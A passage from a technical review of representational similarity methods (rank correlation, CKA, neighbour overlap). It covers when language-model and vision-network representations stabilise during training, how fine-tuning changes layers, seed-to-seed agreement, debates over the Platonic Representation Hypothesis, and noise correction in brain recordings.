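| | cat–tree | eat–sing | cat–eat | cat–sing | tree–eat | tree–sing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Under the hypothesis, each of the first two distances should be smaller than each of the other four. Seven of these eight comparisons agree with the hypothesis and one does not (0.6 against 0.5). The common version of tau divides the difference, 7 − 1 = 6, by √(8 · 15), where 15 is the number of possible comparisons between cells. The result is 0.55.

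If all eight comparisons agreed, tau would still be only 0.73, because the hypothesis matrix contains ties and the model's matrix does not. In a large vocabulary where a share p of word pairs belong to the same class, the maximum tau is about √(2p(1 − p)), or 0.14 if p is 1%. A nearly perfect match with a fine-grained classification can therefore produce a low correlation. Papadimitriou and Prince warn against reading the values as absolute measures and recommend comparing them across checkpoints or hypotheses. Comparisons across checkpoints are safer, since different hypotheses have different maximum values.

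Papadimitriou and Prince found that word meaning took shape early. In Pythia, the correlation with human ratings of word similarity came close to its final value within 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps. Correlations with parts of speech, dictionary tags and verb classes peaked at around 15% of training, then fell somewhat and levelled off. In OLMo, the part-of-speech correlation rose sharply until a similar point, then more slowly.

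A matrix that combined parts of speech with dictionary tags matched Pythia's embeddings best, though its match peaked less clearly. Papadimitriou and Prince take this as a sign that the embeddings reflect combinations of features. But part of the combined matrix's advantage could come from having more distinct distance values, and so fewer ties.

The embeddings kept changing after the levelling off. Each curve tracks only the part of the matrix that its hypothesis describes, so it can flatten while other parts change. When Papadimitriou and Prince subtracted Pythia's matrix at 20,000 steps from the final one, they found that some distances had fallen by as much as 0.476, mostly those between rare technical nouns and their plurals. The largest increase was 0.176. The correlation with word frequency rank also rose steadily throughout training.

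To see which words settled first, researchers divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups and compared each group's similarity matrix with its own final version. The 100 most frequent words settled soonest, although they changed less with each occurrence. At the end of training, most of the less frequent groups still had some of the similarities from their random starting vectors. The likely cause is that rarer words receive too few updates, although the result resembles lazy learning. A stable matrix for rare words may therefore contain structure unrelated to language.

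The most frequent words are mostly function words, such as "the" and "of", so the study can't separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical role.

### City locations that settle early

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small Transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data identified the cities only by code numbers and did not include their coordinates, so any map inside a network had to come from the answers.

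Park studied how a network trained on angles represents cities by plotting the main directions of variance and fitting a linear probe, a regression that predicts a city's coordinates from the hidden activity. The representations of nearby cities first formed clusters while the error stayed on a plateau, then formed a map as the error fell. After about the first 15% of training, the representations were essentially fixed, but the error kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

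A probe can give constant results while the similarity matrix changes, because the probe uses only activity that helps predict the coordinates. Park observed that representations of the same cities learned from different tasks varied substantially in directions the probe doesn't use. The evidence for an early, stable map is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing else in the layer changed. Comparing the full matrix 15% of the way through training with the final one would help show whether the rest of the layer changed.

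Later layers may have learned to use the map better after it stopped changing. Freezing the city representations at 15% and continuing to train the other weights would test this. Papadimitriou and Prince also found 15%, but this is probably a coincidence, since the models and measures were so different.

### When language models settle during pretraining

Each block of a Transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector for that position. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) uses linear CKA to compare these outputs at each checkpoint with those at the last one, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The probe set was the last batch of training text. The checkpoints were closely spaced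 during the first 512 steps and mostly 10,000 steps apart later.

At 20% of training, the average CKA in the largest model was 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with only about 0.5 in the two smallest models. Earlier layers settled first at every size, as in Raghu and colleagues' image networks, but later layers caught up sooner in the larger models.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues suspected that small models settle late because their weights use too few of the available directions. Attention layers that settled early did tend to have weights spread over more directions, with a correlation of at least 0.73 at every model size. For feed-forward layers, the correlation was 0.63 in the smallest model and at most 0.36 in the others. These values depend on the cutoffs for calling a layer "early" and its weights "spread", and the researchers stress that the correlations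 don't establish a cause.

Other measures of Pythia models settle at very different times. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap were close to their final levels after 5,000 steps. How evenly activity spread over directions did not stabilise until about 25% of the way through training, and the number of directions in use rose and then fell. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer with a dictionary of activation vectors and compares the dictionaries.

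| Source | Quantity measured in Pythia | When it settled |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* | CKA and nearest neighbours | by about 4% of training |
| Papadimitriou and Prince | correlation with human similarity ratings | by about 7% |
| *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* | share of variance in the largest direction | at about 25% |
| *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* | dictionaries of the first two layers | in the last third |
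| *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* | dictionaries of the other layers | not before the end |

The models also differ in size, which could explain some of the spread. Still, the finding that "the representation settles early" is incomplete without the quantity that settled. Even the two studies that used CKA disagree, since Diehl Martinez and colleagues still found values well below 1 at 20% of training. They measured what each part of a layer adds to the running vector, and the vector itself may well settle at a different time.

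Checkpoints from other models give less regular results. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) samples 30 of the 267 public checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and compares those from the main stage of pretraining with the untrained network. The embeddings follow a general trend but vary inconsistently from one checkpoint to the next. A researcher with only a few checkpoints could easily mistake this variation for a turning point.

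*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) follows seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B, using the same questions and analysis throughout. Averages across depth fell in OLMo and rose in Apertus, with reversals in both. Some OLMo checkpoints came from later stages with a different kind of training, whereas all the Apertus checkpoints came from pretraining. A jump in a similarity curve may therefore mark a change in the training data or objective, so it is worth checking the training schedule before looking for a new ability.

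The study's error bars come from three sets of questions given to the same checkpoints. They show how much the result varies with the questions, but not how much it would vary across training runs. Each checkpoint's weights also come mostly from the checkpoint before it, so a trend across seven checkpoints is much weaker evidence than the same trend across seven separately trained models would be.

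Comparing the layers of one model with each other can show changes that a comparison with the final checkpoint does not. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), many pairs of layers had similar representations early in language training. Later, the layers separated into blocks, with high CKA within each block and lower CKA between blocks. The blocks were clearest in models that had first trained on formal logical derivations, and this difference persisted to the final checkpoint, after more than 100 billion tokens of text.

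*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models resembled each other more than trained ones did, probably because they shared an architecture. High similarity at the start of training is therefore not evidence of learning, and a falling CKA curve can mean that layers or models are developing different functions.

### Which layers change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Merchant and colleagues (2020), cited by Touchent and de la Clergerie, used CKA to show that fine-tuning BERT mainly changed its top layers. Li, Sen and colleagues found the same in newer models in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on two datasets each for sentiment analysis, question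 answering and translation. All four models changed most in about the last tenth of their layers, where CKA between the original and the fine-tuned model apparently fell to between 0.7 and 0.9.

CKA can fall towards the output even if fine-tuning changes the weights equally in every layer, so a falling curve doesn't show that the upper layers' weights changed most. Suppose a linear network with ten hidden layers carries two independent features of equal variance, and each layer passes them on unchanged. Fine-tuning then makes every layer amplify the first feature by 10%. CKA between the original and the fine-tuned network is 0.996 in layer 1, 0.91 in layer 5 and 0.80 in layer 10. The changes accumulate because each layer receives the altered activity of the one below.

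Li and colleagues also applied each model's output weights directly to its intermediate layers to test how well those layers could already predict the answer. After fine-tuning, the predictions improved mostly in later layers. This test measures something different from CKA, because a layer's activity could rotate into the directions that the output weights use, which would improve the predictions without changing the RSM.

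Attention patterns changed much more in Llama-3.2-1B, with an average divergence of about 7 to 10, than in Llama-2-7B, where it stayed between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes because they already have more reusable features. However, the larger model also made fewer passes through the training data on five of the six datasets.

In continued pretraining, a model keeps learning general language prediction from new text, and the lower layers can be the most important ones to track. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained ModernBERT-type models on biomedical text. These models normally learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. One version kept this objective throughout, while another first learned to predict the next word from the preceding text and then returned to masked words. The added next-word training raised the average score on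 eight French biomedical tasks from 58.9% to 61.6%.

After training, the CKA divergence (1 minus CKA) between the two versions averaged 56.5% on French clinical texts. Two models that had both trained without the detour, and differed only in their random seed, diverged by 49.7%. To separate the effect of the detour from that of the seed, Touchent and de la Clergerie divided each layer's divergence between the two versions by its divergence between seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7, and close to 1 in the middle and upper layers.

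Without this control, the lower layers would have attracted little attention, because the middle and upper layers diverged heavily under both objectives. The control also helps with the bias of CKA. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the probe set had only 500 texts and the smaller model has 768 units per layer. But both comparisons used the same texts and layer widths, so their biases should be similar.

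The models also didn't drift back together. Their overall divergence changed by only 0.6 percentage points during 8 billion further tokens of training on masked words. It would take an intervention to show whether the difference in the lower layers caused the better scores.

### Whether the layers that change most matter most

Li and colleagues tested whether the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were also the most important for the task. They treated each model as a network of connections between its attention heads, feed-forward blocks, input and output. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if a given connection carried the activity from a corrupted input, such as a film review with its emotional words masked. This method multiplies the change in activity by the gradient, so it doesn't require a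 separate experiment for each connection.

They then added up the scores of the 400 most important connections in each layer. To check the estimates, they actually replaced the activity on these connections. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance, but they give no coefficient. Their most direct layer-by-layer comparison used changes in attention patterns instead of CKA.

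The measurements also do not establish whether the changes mattered. The method finds the connections that the fine-tuned model uses for the task, including ones it already had before fine-tuning. A layer can therefore be essential without having changed. To find out whether a change was necessary, researchers would have to prevent or undo it.

Touchent and de la Clergerie did both with the French model. They prevented the changes by freezing groups of layers for part of the training:

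| Frozen layers | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None, with detour | 61.6% |
| Layers 0 to 7, during the detour | 59.3% |
| Layers 8 to 14, during the detour | 61.2% |
| Layers 0 to 7, after the detour | 61.2% |
| None, without detour | 58.9% |

Freezing the lower layers during the detour removed most of its benefit, and the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. Freezing a similar number of middle layers did little harm, so the smaller benefit wasn't simply the result of training fewer layers. The intervention confirmed that the changes to the lower layers were necessary, as the CKA ratios had suggested.

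They then copied groups of layers from the model with the detour into the one without it and tested the result on a single task, where the original models scored 39.9% and 32.8%. Copying the lower layers reduced the second model's score to 31.9%. Copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3%, about a third of the gap, and copying the late layers reduced it slightly. So although the lower layers had to change during training, copying them alone didn't transfer the benefit to another model.

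Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute this to layers adapting to each other during training. Such a transplant can fail even if the two layers have identical RSMs, because one layer's activity may be a rotated version of the other's, which does not fit the weights in the layers above. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that the similarities themselves were unimportant.

A change can also be useful even if other changes would have worked. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models by training only slices of their weight matrices, which are small groups of rows or columns. This performed as well as established methods that train only part of a model. Training a single row or column at a time was often enough, and the choice of slice was not critical. We therefore can't infer where a task requires changes from where ordinary fine-tuning makes them.

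The similarity between representations can help predict how fine-tuning will generalise. Park took a network that had already learned seven geometric tasks and fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one task at a time. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in all the other tasks to a significant extent, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. Transfer between two tasks tended to be better when networks trained separately on those tasks had more similar representations, as measured by CKA. Park finds this correlation puzzling because the fine-tuned network had learned all the tasks together.

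Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a model already has. Li and colleagues found that training on one task usually reduced performance on tasks of a different kind, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more connections. Freezing the shared components improved performance on the other task by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, across all nine combinations they tested. They did not test freezing the same number of other components, so it is unclear whether that would have protected the model just as well.

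## Comparing networks with different seeds, architectures and objectives

Researchers can compare the matrices of separately trained networks even if their inputs differ. For example, a vision model can process photographs while a language model processes their captions, as long as each row stands for the same photograph and caption in both matrices. Comparing networks of different depths requires a rule for matching layers. Some studies compare layers at the same relative depth, while others compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

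A score means little without a few reference points:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| The same two networks, with one network's items shuffled | the score of unrelated matrices |
| Untrained networks of the same architectures | similarity due to architecture and raw inputs |
| Same initial weights, different training data | the effect of the data |
| Same architecture and task, different seeds | the agreement to expect when only chance differs |

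The seed sets a network's random initial weights and usually the order of its training examples. Two networks with the same initial weights are identical before training, so some of their later similarity may come from that shared start. The baseline similarity between untrained networks can even be higher than the similarity between trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

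### Agreement between seeds in small language models

Networks that differ only in their seed can have quite different matrices. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small Transformers on strings from artificial grammars, including one that resembles the programming language Python. Some networks saw the full grammar throughout. Others first trained on a subgrammar, which produces only one component of the full strings, and had correspondingly fewer passes through the full grammar. Schulz and colleagues trained 30 seeds of each version and averaged linear CKA over all 435 pairs:

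| Layers and passes through the subgrammar | Attention, full grammar only | Attention, subgrammar first | Feed-forward, full grammar only | Feed-forward, subgrammar first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 10 passes | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| 2 layers, 20 passes | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| 4 layers, 10 passes | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.469 | 0.491 |

Training on the subgrammar first made the attention parts more alike across seeds but had little effect on the feed-forward parts. The attention parts also learned to separate strings that contained the subgrammar from strings that didn't. This separation can raise CKA by itself if every seed learns it, but it can't fully explain the increase, because agreement also rose on probe sets made up only of subgrammar strings.

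The higher agreement didn't always come with better performance. Starting with the subgrammar could lower the final error of the two-layer networks but not of the four-layer networks, whose agreement rose the most.

### How noise and sample size affect agreement

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied how the training data affect agreement. In their solvable model, a fixed "teacher" produces the targets

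y = w* · x + ε,

where x is a random input with d dimensions and ε is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio R is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Two linear networks with one hidden layer start from small weights, and each learns from its own n examples.

Since there is only one output, each hidden layer ends up with a single direction of variation, so its activity amounts to one number per item. Agreement is the correlation ρ between the two networks' numbers. With α = n/d,

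ρ = R / (R + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = αR / (R + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

Umar and Laio convert ρ into a measure of how well an item's nearest neighbour in one layer predicts which items are near it in the other. For layers that vary along a single direction, linear CKA is ρ². The table gives values for R = 5. The error is the squared error on new items, excluding the noise in their targets, divided by the signal variance.

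| Examples per input dimension (α) | ρ | CKA | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

At α = 1, the interpolation threshold, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training target exactly, including the noise. Its weights then depend so strongly on the noise that agreement between two networks falls to zero and the error grows without limit. More data or a stronger signal increases agreement again.

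Simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units matched the formula. ReLU networks also agreed least near their interpolation threshold, but their agreement didn't fall to zero.

To test real images, Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 25,000 images each, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. Agreement in the second-to-last layer fell as the share of random labels rose, and it was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. Results on MNIST were similar. However, both CIFAR-10 networks in a pair started from the same weights, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the seed. Some of the agreement after training on few images may also come from the shared start.

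### Whether agreement predicts generalisation

Umar and Laio conclude that stronger agreement doesn't necessarily mean better generalisation. In the linear model with α > 1, networks had the same error at every signal-to-noise ratio but agreed more when the ratio was higher.

That result depends on the measure of error. For α > 1, the absolute error depends only on the noise, so strengthening the signal leaves it unchanged. The error relative to the signal is exactly 1/ρ − 1, so agreement predicts it perfectly. For α < 1, the conclusion holds even for the relative error. In the table, networks with α = 0.9 agree more than networks with α = 0.1, yet their error is about twice as large.

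They also compared a linear network with a ReLU network trained on the same data. The linear network generalised better at almost every sample size, but neighbours in the ReLU layer predicted neighbours in the linear layer better than the reverse. These results are compatible because the linear layer keeps little besides the one direction it needs, while a richer layer can contain that direction but use it less effectively. CKA gives the same score whichever layer comes first, so it would miss this asymmetry.

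### When more data does not make seeds agree

Networks trained from different seeds can disagree for reasons other than noisy data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained linear autoencoders, which compress their input into a hidden layer and reconstruct it. Each run had its own random initial weights and training data. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size reached a CKA of 0.99, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data.

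The cause is the difference in scale between the two layers of weights, which varies from one random start to the next. Weight decay or very small initial weights largely remove this difference, and with either one, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. More data is therefore enough in Umar and Laio's model, where small initial weights have already removed the difference, but not here.

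Shi and colleagues then trained image networks on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. With weight decay and 250,000 images, distances between items in the coordinates that feed the output layer were similar in all 96 pairs of runs. Without weight decay, the items' nearest neighbours still matched in all 96 pairs, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not match reliably. Networks can therefore match on nearest neighbours more easily than on distances.

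### Wide, deep and Transformer networks

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers across seeds, and early comparisons of architectures then relied on layer-by-layer CKA plots. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks became more similar to each other as they got wider, and that early layers reached their maximum similarity at smaller widths than later layers. CKA is biased, so a trend like this needs to be compared with the result for shuffled items.

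In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) applied the method to residual networks of many widths and depths. In networks that were very large for their training set, many consecutive layers had almost the same matrix and formed a bright square in the plot. They called this "block structure". A single direction accounted for most of the variance in these layers. Networks trained from different seeds matched well outside the block but not inside it.

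In 2022, the same researchers traced the block to a small number of images that evoked very large activations, often images with similar backgrounds. Different seeds had different dominant images, which explains why their blocks didn't match. This is the weakness of CKA described earlier, in which a few items determine the score. A bright block is therefore weak evidence that the layers do little or that they treat ordinary images alike.

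Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared vision Transformers with convolutional networks in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* Layers at different depths were much more alike in the Transformer than in the convolutional network. Roughly the lower half of a residual network matched only the lowest quarter of a Transformer. One likely reason is that attention can combine information from the whole image in the first layer, whereas a convolution covers only a small patch there.

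Part of the similarity between the Transformer's layers came from its skip connections, which carry activity past each block. When the skip connection was removed from one block, the layers before it no longer resembled the layers after it. A difference between two CKA plots may therefore reflect how activity passes through the architecture as well as what the networks learned.

### Which states different objectives treat as alike

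The learning objective can also change the matrix. In the maze experiment by Halvagal and colleagues, the reward-predicting network grouped positions with equivalent roles, while the action-learning network grouped positions that require the same move.

Two positions are equivalent if relabelling the positions and moves turns one into the other without changing any reward or transition. Suppose the goal in a 2-by-2 grid is at the top right and the start is at the bottom left. The other two corners are then equivalent, even though the move that reaches the goal is "right" from one and "up" from the other.

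The two groupings could be separated in the maze because only 2.4% of pairs were equivalent, while 30% shared the best move. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared the best move, which explains why the first network showed some similarity for pairs with the same best move too. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best move were equivalent, so overlap can't explain the second network's grouping.

The two algorithms also collected their data differently. The first, DQN, learned from stored past experience, whereas the second, PPO, learned only from its current behaviour. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a network with SARSA, which predicts reward like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. It grouped equivalent positions, as DQN did, so the objective probably caused the grouping. But the maze can't show whether DQN recognises the symmetry itself, because equivalent positions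 also have the same expected reward.

The pattern also appeared in a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong, though mirrored states were less similar there, especially in Pong. Among three Atari games, DQN usually benefited more than PPO from earlier training on another game. The main exception was transfer from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. These results come from three seeds, and Halvagal and colleagues note that the link between the grouping and transfer is only a correlation.

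Objectives can also change distances without changing which items are closest. Shi and colleagues analyse contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give matching items similar patterns and other items different ones. Two common versions of the objective can learn the same relation, but a squared distance D under one becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

under the other, where t is a constant called the temperature. For t = 0.5, distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so every nearest neighbour is too, but their ratios change and CKA stays below 1.

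Networks can still need a huge amount of data before they rank distances in exactly the same order. In simulations with eight probe items, none of 96 pairs of networks ranked all 28 distances identically after up to 268 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. These results come from an idealised model, and several of its predictions did not hold in trained image networks.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

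In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. As part of their evidence, they compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each image–caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models shared. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%. Both the overlap and CKA rose with the language model's performance.

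*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that much of the rise in CKA came from model size. Larger models have wider layers, which raise CKA by chance when there are few items. They also have more layers, and the highest score among many comparisons tends to be higher even if the models are unrelated. To correct for both, the paper shuffles the items many times, finds the highest score over all layers each time, and takes a threshold τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

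(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score s is below τ.

Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and calls this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

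### Objections to the calibration

Shi and colleagues reply that calibrating the highest score can itself remove a trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. The highest observed score comes from the first pair, but the threshold of about 0.40 comes from the second, which has the highest shuffled score. The calibrated score is therefore 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would have scored 0.44. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

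They tested this with 17 vision models and four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between the size of the language model and the highest CKA:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, from the middle or end of each model, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that the question of convergence in CKA remains open.

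This reply doesn't establish convergence either. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum still reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. Even the trend in neighbour overlap is less secure than it first appears, because it depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before normalising the patterns. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

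### Neighbours in larger probe sets

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) challenges the evidence from neighbour overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, it found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger probe sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. The paper concludes that the models share only coarse structure.

Adding items makes neighbour overlap a stricter test, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer and harder to tell apart. When Shi and colleagues increased a probe set from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But chance overlap fell from 0.039 to 0.0006, so observed overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. Between Pythia models that differed only in their seed, overlap hardly fell. Vision and language models therefore share more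 neighbours than chance would produce, but they agree much less on fine distinctions than two seeds of one model do.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that neighbour overlap and CKA also differ in what they compare, since neighbour overlap concerns relations between items and CKA concerns distances. The paper looks for larger shared structure in minimum spanning trees, which connect all items with the shortest total length of links. Each tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from nearest neighbours. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs of models, but showed no established trend with model size.

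Vision and language models differ in which pairs of items they place farther apart, whereas the two contrastive objectives differ only in the scale of the distances. When Shi and colleagues allowed any increasing function to relate the vision and language distances, it explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence that different networks converge on similar representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls that evidence overwhelming, but notes that similarity measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Similar training data or architectures could also make models alike, and a similarity score alone can't rule that out.

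### Similar representations and different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* tests whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. It compares 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). These results are the opposite of what one would expect if models became alike because they represented the world correctly.

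The paper suggests that models spread their attention more evenly over hard problems, which makes their activity less specific to each model. Attention was spread more evenly on hard problems in the six models tested, but this is only a correlation.

A second comparison separates the layers before and after the point where a linear classifier can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The drop could mean that models encode a problem similarly and then process it differently, but it may depend heavily on how the paper divides the layers, since the paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

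The classifiers also transferred between models, predicting correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions they used changed at most 5.5% of answers on average. The paper concludes that the shared information has little influence on the models' behavior. However, the models may not use information about whether an answer will be correct to choose that answer, so removing it might change little even if the models reason alike.

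The effect of difficulty also varied by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for truthfulness, but by only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems, at 0.76 compared with 0.89 on easy ones. The paper attributes this to arithmetic problems having few methods of solution, so that successful models have to work in similar ways. If so, formal logic should show the same pattern as mathematics, which the paper leaves to later work.

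## Following learning and drift in brains

In an artificial network, researchers can record every hidden unit exactly at any saved checkpoint. Brain recordings are noisy, cover a small share of the neurons, and often include different neurons each day. Neuroscientists can still compare similarity matrices across days, people and species, but they first have to estimate the matrices from these limited recordings.

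### Noise in the measured patterns

An fMRI scan divides the brain into voxels, small blocks whose signal reflects blood flow around many thousands of neurons. Electrodes record single cells. With either method, showing someone the same picture twice gives two different response patterns.

This noise inflates distances. Items a and b from the report's first example have patterns (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to every channel raises their average squared distance from 5 to 11, because each of the three channels adds a variance of 1 from each item. The squared distance between two presentations of the same item averages 6, although the true distance is 0. The inner product of a and b still averages 1, but their average squared lengths rise from 5 and 2 to 8 and 5, so the cosine falls from 0.32 to about 0.16.

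Cross-validated distances remove this bias. If a1 and b1 come from one scanning run and a2 and b2 from another, the cross-validated squared distance is

(a1 − b1) · (a2 − b2).

The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the noise terms average to zero and the expected value is 5 again. A single estimate can be negative, even though a squared distance cannot, because noisy estimates of a true zero must fall on both sides of zero to average zero. Many researchers first rescale the voxels so that the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across them.

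Pictures shown within seconds of each other also share slow fluctuations in the fMRI signal, which makes their patterns look alike. Cross-validation helps with this only if the order of the pictures differs between runs.

Even a perfect model can't fully match a noisy matrix. Researchers estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well different people's matrices agree. The usual lower estimate is the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean matrix of everyone else. The upper estimate includes that person in the mean. Noisier data lower the ceiling, so reaching it may be only weak evidence for a model.

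### When a sample of neurons is enough

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, note that measurements preserve the distances between patterns very well if they sample random dimensions of the neural activity. If each measurement is a sum of all the neurons' activity with random Gaussian weights, a squared distance estimated from n measurements has a typical relative error of √(2/n). That is 14% for 100 measurements and 4.5% for 1,000, however many neurons the region contains.

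Sampling single neurons works less well if only a few of them carry a distinction. Suppose 10 neurons out of 10,000 respond differently to two items. A random sample of 200 neurons has about an 82% chance of missing all 10, in which case the two items look identical. If the sample includes just one of them, the distinction looks about five times as large as it is.

Real brain recordings rarely sample neurons at random. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that neurons with similar responses often lie close together in sensory areas, and that different cell types may play different roles in learning. Electrodes in one small patch can therefore overrepresent a few features. Voxels average over neighbouring neurons, so opposite preferences within a voxel may cancel out.

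### Inferior temporal cortex and a trained image network

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, describes how his group recorded one or two IT cells at a time in two monkeys, collecting the responses of 674 cells to the same 1,084 pictures over several months. They could then treat the cells as one population, although most had never been recorded together. Pictures from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns of response across the cells.

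Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used monkey recordings by Kiani and colleagues and fMRI data from people. Both datasets covered the same 92 pictures of isolated objects, and the human data included four more. In both species, the matrices separated animate from inanimate things. Human and animal faces formed a single cluster, even though the faces differ widely in shape, colour and pose.

They compared these matrices with 37 model representations, using a version of Kendall's tau that divides by all possible comparisons, including ties. With this version, the invented example with "cat", "tree", "eat" and "sing" would score 6/15, or 0.40, instead of 0.55. The noise ceiling for human IT was between 0.26 and 0.48, but two monkeys were too few to estimate a ceiling for the monkey data.

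| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Model of primary visual cortex | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| HMAX, a model based on the visual pathway | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 27 models with little or no training on labels, combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Trained convolutional network, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Trained convolutional network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Trained convolutional network, output scores | 0.13 | 0.18 |
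| Animate–inanimate score alone | 0.25 | 0.20 |
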